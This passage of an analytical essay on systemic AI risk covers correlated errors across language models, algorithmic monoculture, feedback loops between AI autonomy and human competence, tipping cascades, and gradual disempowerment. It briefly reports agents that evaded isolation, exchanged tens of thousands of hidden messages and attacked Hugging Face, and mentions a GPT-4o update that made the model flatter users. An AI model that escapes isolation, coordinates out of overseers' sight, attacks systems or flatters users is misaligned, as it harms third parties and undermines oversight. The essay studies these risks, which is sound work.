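In the third row, the weakest hospital keeps its ability until D reaches 50 + 9 × 3, or 77. Without its help, the next hospital can keep its ability only until D reaches 52 + 8 × 3, or 76. D has already passed that level, so the second hospital flips immediately, and so do all the others. The hospitals flip one at a time when their thresholds are further apart than c, and together when they are closer. The last row shows that identical parts can also flip together without any connection, because the same pressure acts on all of them.

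At D = 76 the third network has not lost a single hospital, and nothing in its structure shows that it is one point from collapse. Scheffer and colleagues write that diversity and connectivity affect whether a system has a tipping point, but that nobody can yet use them to measure how close it is. They add that repeated recovery from local damage can give a false impression of resilience. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from repeated tropical storms, then collapsed in the 1980s after a disease outbreak among sea urchins. Quick recovery from AI outages could mislead in the same way, because other models were still working during most of them.

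### Counting models by their share of use

The simplest measure of similarity is the *effective number* of models, 1/Σs², where s is each model's share of use. If four models have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of use, the sum of squares is 0.30 and the effective number is 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equally used models.

The effective number depends on what counts as a separate model. If the two largest models are versions of one base model, the shares become 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the effective number falls to 1.9. Published information may not reveal that two models are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two.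 *Distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, can also make models alike, and a count of suppliers would not show this.

Published market data are often too coarse for the formula. In the British financial survey, the three largest AI model suppliers had 54 per cent of firms' relationships with such suppliers. The effective number could be anywhere from 3.4 to 10.3, depending on how the 54 per cent is divided among those three and the rest among the others. The survey figures also measure shares of relationships rather than shares of use.

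### Counting models by their errors

Using models from different companies adds little safety if they fail on the same cases. If five models each err in 5 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, all five err together in 0.05⁵ of cases, or about three in ten million. Now suppose a shared cause, such as the same false claim in their training data, makes all five err in 4 per cent of cases, and each errs independently in about 1 per cent of the rest. Each model's error rate is still 5 per cent, but all five err together more than 100,000 times as often.

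The correlation between any two models' errors in this example is 0.79. If n models have the same average correlation ρ, their average error varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.79 are worth 1.2 by this measure. However many models people add, the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula 1/(Σs² + ρ(1 − Σs²)) combines both measures. For the four shares above, it gives 3.3 if errors are independent, as before, and 1.4 if their correlation is 0.56.

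*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models still do not determine how often *all* the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. In the first case, no model is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a different pair is wrong on each remaining quarter. In the second case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a different single model is wrong on each remaining quarter. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both cases, but all three never fail together in the first case and do so on a quarter of questions in the second. The rate of joint failure therefore has to be measured separately.

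### How far models share their errors

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the first set and 60 per cent in the second, compared with 13 and 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some of the excess is harmless, because even unrelated models tend to choose a wrong answer that looks plausible. In the first set, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

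*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right 81 per cent of the time.

In one experiment, nine models judged, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the analysis allowed for real differences in accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41). An organisation that uses one AI model to review another's code could be misled in the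 same way.

These models are old, but newer ones appear to share even more of their errors with one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested current models by having them choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with known solutions.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
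| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the six leading models, judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as the Gemini models were with one another (0.40). If that holds more widely, counting suppliers would miss most of the similarity. Question difficulty, measured by the small models' mistakes, did not explain the correlation, and Hossain and colleagues do not claim to know its cause.

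One possible explanation is that progress removes the errors unique to each model faster than the errors models share. *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes this in an economic model. If each model's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent while the shared portion of its errors rises from 20 to 60 per cent, shared errors rise from 2 to 3 per cent of all cases, even though each model makes half as many errors.

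The evidence is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, but 0.90 among a group of other models. With so few tasks, the figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere between −0.13 and 0.36. Even the top of that range is slightly below the average correlations of 0.40 or more among the leading models in the judging experiment, so similarity may depend heavily on the task.

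Measured similarity also depends on how researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Because the same outcome is subtracted from each model's forecast, the errors can correlate even when the forecasts are independent. For example, if half of the events happen and two forecasters guess independently around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors correlate at 0.86. A high correlation of this kind is therefore weak evidence of similarity unless it is compared with the correlation expected from independent forecasters.

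### When every model fails

Chen directly measured how often AI models all fail on the same problem. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested, from 21 groups of developers, failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 per cent. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same five. But on multiple-choice science questions, which were tested on 52 models, there was no question that all 52 got wrong.

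The question format explains much of this contrast. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, all the models failed on ten of them. With options, even a weak model sometimes guesses correctly, so in a large group at least one model usually gets the question right. Most real work has no answer options, so multiple-choice tests may understate the risk of joint failure.

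Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect, because a wrong key makes every correct model appear to fail. If 2 per cent of the mathematics problems had wrong keys, that alone could account for well over a third of the joint failures. Automatic grading also introduces errors, and an earlier version of Chen's grading program had to be replaced because it misread long-winded answers. Anyone who uses this measure should have people check every question that all models fail, which is practical because there are few of them.

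Small numbers also make it less useful for tracking trends. With two separate sets of 330 questions, a rise in joint failures from 4 to 8 per cent would be only about 2.2 standard errors. Using the same questions each time would make the comparison more precise, as long as the questions stay out of the models' training data.

### Similar answers and similar errors

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and found average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between different models. When asked for a metaphor about time, many models compared it to a river.

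Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that similarity was measured against answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request will be more alike than those, whoever writes them. Some similarity remained when they used a stricter baseline, but they leave open whether the effect is real. They also found that changing the prompts reliably made the answers more varied.

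Similarity in the meaning of models' answers seems to matter little to whether the models fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended requests with their wrong answers on ten other tests. Among equally capable models, those whose answers had similar meanings were no more likely to share errors (the correlation between difference in meaning and shared errors was −0.02).

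A measure based on file compression did somewhat better. Two texts with the same patterns compress well together, even if their meanings differ. Shared errors above chance were about half as frequent in the most different pairs of models by this measure as in the least different pairs. The relation was still weak (−0.15), so testing the models on the work in question is still the better way to find out whether they fail together.

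### The same decision everywhere

An error in a model has larger social effects when many organisations use that model to make the same kind of decision. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this problem, known as *algorithmic monoculture*, in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a common scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier but independent judgements would. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied one consequence, *systemic exclusion*, in which every employer rejects the same applicant. They proposed that sharing components, such as a base model or training data, makes such outcomes more likely.

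Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 models. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If every employer used the same model, three quarters of applicants would get no interview, because all the employers would choose the same quarter. If 20 employers each chose at random, 0.3 per cent would get none (0.75²⁰). When 20 employers each used a different model, about 20 per cent got none, roughly what five or six employers choosing at random would produce. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and independent human recruiters would have rejected many of them too.

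Monoculture also had benefits. When applicants in the simulation could choose among offers and employers filled their places, applicants who got a job got employers they preferred if every employer used the same model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with each company's latest model. Those models shared more errors than a random selection, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

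### Do copies of one model act as one?

Copies of a model have the same weights, so their errors should be more alike than those of different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors on estimation questions correlated at 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. At these correlations, thirty answers from different models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and thirty from one model to 1.1, because averaging repeated answers reduces their randomness but not the model's bias.

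Instructions can still make copies of a model err differently. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model bet on the answers to questions. The ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did no better than one copy. But when some copies had instructions to bet against the truth, their errors correlated negatively (−0.33) with the other copies' errors.

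Roughly 700 agents from a group of some 1,200 attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR found that these agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if all of them ran on the same model, they did not act as a unit, since about 500 did not join the attack. Some of those 500 may have refused, but others may never have seen the plan or may have had different work to do.

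A single incident cannot show how strongly the agents' choices depended on one another, because an outcome of 700 participants is compatible with both independent and correlated choices. If each agent had decided independently with a 58 per cent chance of joining, the number of participants would vary by about 17 between such incidents. With a correlation of 0.5 between their choices, it would vary by about 420.

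Researchers could measure the correlation in a sealed simulation by giving the same opportunity to 20 groups of 50 agents. The share that joined would vary between groups by about 7 percentage points if the agents decided independently, and by about 35 points with a correlation of 0.5. Researchers could also block messages between agents in half of the groups. If just as many agents join in those groups, the cause is the model or its instructions, as in the last row of the hospital table. If far fewer join, the behaviour spreads from agent to agent, and cutting their connections would limit it.

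### The case for fewer models

A single model is easier to inspect than ten. Suppose that inspectors have 1,000 hours in total, and that spending h hours on a model gives them a probability of 1 − e^(−h/500) of finding its one serious fault. With one model, they would miss the fault 14 per cent of the time. With ten models that have different faults, they could spend 100 hours on each and would miss each fault 82 per cent of the time. The chance of missing all ten is 0.82¹⁰, or 14 per cent, so diversity does not make a complete failure any less likely, and on average six times as much work runs on a model with an undetected fault.

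If each of ten developers instead spends 1,000 hours on its own model, the chance of missing all ten independent faults is about two in a billion. Diversity therefore helps most when inspection effort grows with the number of models and the models' faults are independent. The evidence on shared errors makes that independence doubtful.

When everyone uses the same model, a correction reaches them all at once, but so does a bad update, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

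Adding models for diversity can also bring in weak ones. Chen tried all 455 combinations of three models from a group of 15. On hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when the models were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The majority vote of Hossain and colleagues' eleven judges was likewise less accurate than that of the best three, even though the eleven had a much higher effective number.

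Unlike a voter, a standby is used only after the main model has failed. In the same judging experiment, when one of the three best judges is wrong, another of them is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A small open model is wrong on a third of all cases but on about 45 per cent of those that one of the best judges gets wrong, which is barely better than chance. An organisation should therefore test a possible standby on the cases its main model gets wrong, because a high overall score is a poor guide to performance on them.

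## How the variables drive one another

AI models can fail together because they are similar. A change in capability, review, competence or dependence may also cause a change in the next, even though these variables are of different kinds. For example, staff who are out of practice probably review AI output less well, and their organisation finds it harder to switch the AI off. One failing part might therefore cause another to fail that would have kept working on its own, which is the simplest kind of tipping cascade.

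### The links and the evidence for them

In the table, a plus sign means the second quantity rises when the first rises, and a minus sign means it falls. A link is "measured" if someone has observed the two quantities changing together, "modelled" if it follows from equations with assumed strengths, and "conjectured" if it rests on argument alone.

| Link | Sign | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
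| AI capability → volume of output | + | Measured | Changes per developer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied |
| Volume of output → depth of review | − | Measured | Comments per line fell by more than half in open-source projects |
| Depth of review → autonomy granted to AI | − | Conjectured | Unreviewed changes multiplied at one company, but elsewhere people began to review agents' work more |
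| Autonomy and use → unaided competence | − | Measured over hours to months, modelled over years | Lower quiz scores among programmers, mixed results in colonoscopy |
| Unaided competence → depth of review | + | Conjectured | Checking code takes skills that AI users learned less well |
| Unaided competence → dependence | − | Modelled | The models of Park and colleagues and of Lambiotte |
| Dependence → readiness to withdraw AI | − | Conjectured | OpenAI brought GPT-4o back when users objected, but developers have also made costly pauses |

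The evidence for the first two links comes from before-and-after comparisons in programming. At the company He and colleagues studied, management had also asked for twice the output, so better models were not the only cause of the change.

Dependence is the loss that withdrawal would cause, so the claim that greater dependence makes withdrawal more damaging is true by definition, and no data could count for or against it. The last row of the table contains the claim that needs evidence.

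Some of the links form loops. More autonomy lowers competence, lower competence makes review thinner, and thinner review may lead to more autonomy. A loop reinforces itself if it has an even number of minus signs, and this one has two. (Capability has a loop of its own where AI speeds up AI research.)

A self-reinforcing loop need not run away, however. Suppose that a ten per cent rise in autonomy lowers competence by five per cent, that this makes review four per cent thinner, and that thinner review raises autonomy by two per cent. The loop then returns a fifth of the original rise, so its *gain* g is 0.2. If autonomy would return to its usual level at rate k without the loop, and the links act quickly, a small excess u follows

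du/dt = −k(1 − g) · u

The recovery time is 1/(k(1 − g)), where g is the gain of the loop and k is the recovery rate when the gain is zero. A gain of 0.2 lengthens the recovery time by a quarter, and a gain of 0.9 makes it ten times as long. The system stops recovering only when the gain reaches 1. The gain is the product of the strengths of all the links, so it can't be calculated if any one of them is unknown. Two of the three strengths in this loop are conjectures.

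### Links that push back

Other links work against the decline. Serious incidents can lead developers to pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, although nobody has measured how much autonomy or capability those pauses held back. Incidents can also lead governments to regulate, as they have in aviation, but it is a conjecture that AI incidents will produce effective regulation. Outages make people practise, though the only support for this is Park and colleagues' model.

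If such responses contribute a gain of −0.4 to a loop whose gain was 0.9, the net gain falls to 0.5, and recovery takes twice as long as it would without any loop, rather than ten times as long. Anyone who draws only the reinforcing links will therefore predict far too much instability.

But these brakes depend on people noticing that something has gone wrong. Thin review catches fewer faults, so fewer incidents come to light and there is less pressure for a pause. A more reliable AI system also gives people fewer occasions to practise. Both brakes may therefore be weakest when the decline has gone furthest. A late and forceful correction can also make a system swing, as the late motor did in the drone researchers' example of a weight on a spring.

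### When one part tips another

Let x measure how far an organisation's staff have lost their unaided competence, and y how far the organisation has lost the ability to withdraw its AI. Low values are healthy. Suppose that

dx/dt = x − x³ + c

dy/dt = y − y³ + 0.2 + 0.1(x + 1)

The pressure to use AI, c, is the control parameter for x. The constant 0.2 is y's own driver. The last term is the coupling, through which lost competence makes withdrawal harder. In these equations, y does not affect x.

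These equations come from climate science. *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (Klose, Wunderling and colleagues, 2021) used them to clarify what researchers meant by cascades among parts of the climate such as the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation. The review *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* (2024) concludes that such cascades cannot be ruled out at 1.5 to 2 degrees of warming, over centuries to millennia. The equations are deliberately simple, and the numbers here are not estimates for any organisation.

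Each part rests where its cubic term balances its total push, which for x means x³ − x = c. As x rises from −1, x³ − x increases to a maximum of 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577. A larger push leaves no resting point on the healthy side, so each part tips when its total push exceeds 0.385.

At c = 0, x rests at −1 and y receives only its own driver, 0.2. As c increases, x rises gradually to −0.577, which brings y's input to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.423, or 0.24, still well below its threshold. When c passes 0.385, x jumps to about 1.15. This raises y's input to 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.15, or 0.42, and y tips too, even though its own driver is still 0.2.

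Returning c to zero does not undo this, because x only falls back to 1 and y still receives a push of 0.40. If the organisation then retrains everyone and brings x back to −1, the push on y falls to 0.2, but a tipped y returns only when the push drops below −0.385, so in this model rebuilding competence does not restore the ability to withdraw the AI.

Once x has tipped, y takes about 11 units of time to pass zero, which leaves some time to act. Klose and colleagues call the second transition inevitable, and it is if nothing else changes. But y recovers if the organisation cuts y's own driver from 0.2 to 0.1 within about nine units, perhaps by reopening a manual fallback. After that, a cut of that size is too late.

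How the cascade unfolds depends on how close y was to its threshold at the start.

| y's own driver | Push on y just before x tips | Push on y just after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.37 | y holds until c reaches about 1.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 | y follows x |
| 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.56 | y tips almost together with x |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.58 | y has already tipped, at c = 0.33 |

The first three rows correspond to what Klose and colleagues call a *two-phase*, a *domino* and a *joint* cascade. The two-phase cascade is by far the easiest to stop, because holding c steady after the first transition prevents the second.

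In the fourth row, the affected part fails before the part that drives it. Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) describe several such sequences in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*. The part that receives the push, called *downstream*, can tip first if it starts close to its threshold or the coupling is strong. If it moves much faster than the *upstream* part, it can also begin and finish tipping while the upstream part is still tipping. A slow downstream part may survive a short push past its threshold. The largest push it can survive is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the push's duration, so a push that lasts twice as long can be only about a quarter as large.

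The coupling can also protect y. The push on y can also be written as 0.3 + 0.1x, and in that form a healthy x at −1 takes 0.1 off y's driver. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (Klose, Karle and colleagues, 2019) uses this form and finds that a healthy upstream part raises the level at which the downstream part tips. Competent staff may similarly let an organisation use more AI without losing the ability to withdraw it.

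### Which part gives the warning

Near its resting point, x recovers at the rate 3x² − 1, and y at the rate 3y² − 1. Someone who timed both while c rose would find these recovery times:

| c | Recovery time of x | Recovery time of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | 5.3 | 0.86 |

At c = 0.38, just before the cascade, x takes ten times as long to recover as at the start, but y takes only 13 per cent longer, a change that would be hard to detect in most records. Because y is stable until x tips, a manager who watched only y would miss the danger from x and conclude that y was safe. Klose and colleagues likewise found that autocorrelation and variance rose in the leading part before a domino cascade and stayed flat in the follower.

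In a two-phase cascade, the follower (y) gives a signal only after the first part (x) has tipped. When y's own driver is 0.15, its recovery time jumps from 0.74 to 2.6 as x tips. Klose and colleagues caution that no particular size of jump means that y will tip too, because a smaller jump also occurs when y is in no danger of tipping.

In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a forecast could do better. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line if the control parameter rises steadily. Their method fits a line to the squared recovery rate and extends it to predict whether the rate will come near zero within a set time. They ran 1,000 simulations for each test, and the system tipped in some of them. They scored the forecasts by the area under the ROC curve, which plots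 hits against false alarms. This area is the same measure as the probability of superiority in the drone experiment, where 0.5 means chance.

Forecasts for a single part, like the one upstream, were good shortly before tipping but soon lost their value at longer range. Forecasts for a downstream part that moved 20 times as fast had some skill, though less than those for the upstream part, when the downstream part responded to the upstream part's position at all times, as y does here. They were no better than chance when the upstream part pushed the downstream part only while tipping.

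Melting ice is the climate example of the second kind, since most fresh water reaches the ocean while the ice sheet is collapsing. Something similar might happen in a hospital if many experienced doctors left within a year. The remaining doctors would spend that year on handovers, and the load on review would peak and then ease, so earlier review data would not show the effect.

In the worked example, the square of y's recovery rate falls from 1.74 at c = 0 to 1.35 at c = 0.38. Extending a straight line through those two points predicts tipping at about c = 1.7, where the line reaches zero, but y tips once c passes 0.385.

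Ashwin and colleagues also obtained false alarms when the driver rose towards the threshold and then turned back. For AI, a pause or a new rule could turn the driver back. A forecast made shortly beforehand would then predict a transition that never came. Public forecasts of this kind are hard to score because the forecast itself might have prompted the pause.

### Networks of many parts

A system often has many parts, such as hundreds of hospitals that share staff, with only one observation of each. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) derives how the spread of values across such a network behaves as the network approaches its first transition. The growing fluctuations concentrate in one pattern of change across the parts. Each part's own variance grows in proportion to v², where v is the part's share in that pattern. A hospital with a share of 0.5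 therefore gives a signal 25 times as strong as one with a share of 0.1, and a hospital with no share gives no signal.

The spread across the network also includes ordinary differences between its parts. Suppose four hospitals have usual backlogs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 scans, which have a variance of 667. If each backlog also fluctuates independently with a variance of 25, the expected total is 692. If the variance of those fluctuations quadruples to 100, the total rises only 11 per cent, to 767. If the usual backlogs also converge to 26, 42, 58 and 74, the total falls to 527. The network then looks calmer than it did at 692, although each backlog fluctuates more.

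Masuda's analysis supports a simple remedy, which is to subtract each part's own earlier average before calculating the spread. With the usual levels unchanged, the variance in the example would then rise from 25 to 100. (A baseline estimated from a few observations adds a constant error.)

The remedy fails if all parts share equally in the pattern, as identical hospitals with identical connections would, because they then rise and fall together and the spread between them does not grow. The similarity that makes a joint collapse more likely can therefore also hide it from anyone who looks only at differences between hospitals.

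Close to the transition, one random movement dominates the whole network, so a variance estimate from a single snapshot has a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean, however many hospitals the snapshot covers. Repeated snapshots, far enough apart in time, improve the estimate more than adding hospitals does.

### Two accounts of coupled decline

Two accounts of AI risk attribute loss of control to linked declines rather than a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts *decisive* risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms from AI interact and wear down economic and political institutions until an event they could once have withstood triggers a collapse.

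In early-warning theory's terms, the accumulating harms shrink the basin until a shock that would once have been harmless pushes the system out of it. People looking back would naturally blame that shock. If Kasirzadeh is right, it is worth looking for slower recovery from small disturbances, because resilience falls before the final shock arrives. A decisive takeover, however, could happen without this slowing.

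Harms need not accumulate if societies can absorb many at once and repair the damage in between, but repair relies on the same institutions that the harms damage. Whether damage outpaces repair depends on the loop's gain, and Kasirzadeh's argument makes a gain near 1 conceivable without showing that it is likely.

The other account, *gradual disempowerment*, comes from a paper that Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in early 2025, and it doesn't require any AI system to seek power. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates it with a hammer factory whose owner does not want to dismiss anyone. A rival replaces its workers with cheaper machines, customers buy the cheaper hammers, and the owner has to do the same or close. Armies face the same pressure because a side that waits for human decisions is slower.

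Kulveit argues that states treat citizens well partly because they need them to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. He compares a state run largely by AI to oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most citizens for revenue. Economy, government and culture also influence one another, so people who lose their place in one are less able to defend their place in the others.

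Norway doesn't fit the comparison well, because it is a stable democracy with a great deal of oil. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and Norwegians still staff its courts, ministries and army, which would no longer be true if AI took over that work too. The example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers, but it does not show that they would survive if the government didn't need people at all.

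A more basic objection is that if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, people could ask them to prevent all this. The standard answer is the factory owner's situation. An AI adviser could explain that everyone would be better off if no factory replaced its workers, but an owner who followed this advice without the others would still go bankrupt. The owner needs an agreement that binds competitors. AI might make such agreements easier to negotiate and enforce, which would make the account much weaker.

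Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that removing people from a process worsens oversight and erodes the overseer's skill, which are two of the links in the table. She recommends *strategic friction*, meaning fixed steps at which a person has to take part. The article gives no measurements for either link.

Neither account requires a fold. If influence declined smoothly, the levels of the variables would be more informative than their fluctuations. CBS News suggests, as a first step, recording how much work people cede to AI and what kind. These records would be useful with or without a tipping point.

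### Reading several indicators together

When several indicators worsen at once, the first thing to establish is whether they share a disturbance or a weakness. A flu outbreak can lengthen every department's backlog in the same week without making any department less resilient. Take two similar departments, each of which recovers at rate a on its own and passes on its troubles to the other with strength b. If independent disturbances strike them, their backlogs have a correlation of

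b/a

and the slowest joint recovery has the rate a − b. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the correlation is 0.2 and the recovery time 1.25. If a falls to 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.8 and the recovery time to 20. Rising correlation is therefore a warning sign as long as the disturbances stay independent. If they do not, it proves little, and it is better to time each department's recovery from a disturbance that struck it alone.

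The order in which indicators decline suggests where to look, but it is weak evidence of what caused what. If the links in the table hold, volume should rise first, then review should become thinner, and competence and the readiness to withdraw AI should fall later. But the same order could appear without those links, because a fast variable responds sooner than a slow one to the same cause. A backlog can grow within days of a new model's arrival and skill decline only after months, even if neither affects the other. A downstream part near its threshold can also tip before the part that pushed it. Intervention gives better evidence. If a hospital retrains half of its departments, chosen at random, and their review improves as well, competence affects review. The experiment would also measure the strength of this link, which is so far only a conjecture.

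Combining the indicators into one average is risky. Suppose five indicators all scored 75 out of 100 last year, and this year four score 90 and unaided competence scores 20. The average has risen from 75 to 76, even though unaided competence has collapsed and could bring down the others. Weighting does not solve the problem, because a good score for adoption or speed cannot make up for having nobody who can take over.

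Watching the lowest score instead avoids this but causes more false alarms. If each of five indicators has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a quarter, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent. Requiring the same indicator to raise an alarm in two successive quarters reduces that to about 1 per cent but delays the warning by three months. That delay is acceptable for competence, which changes over years, but not for a review queue that can overflow in a week, where it is better to repeat the measurement within days.
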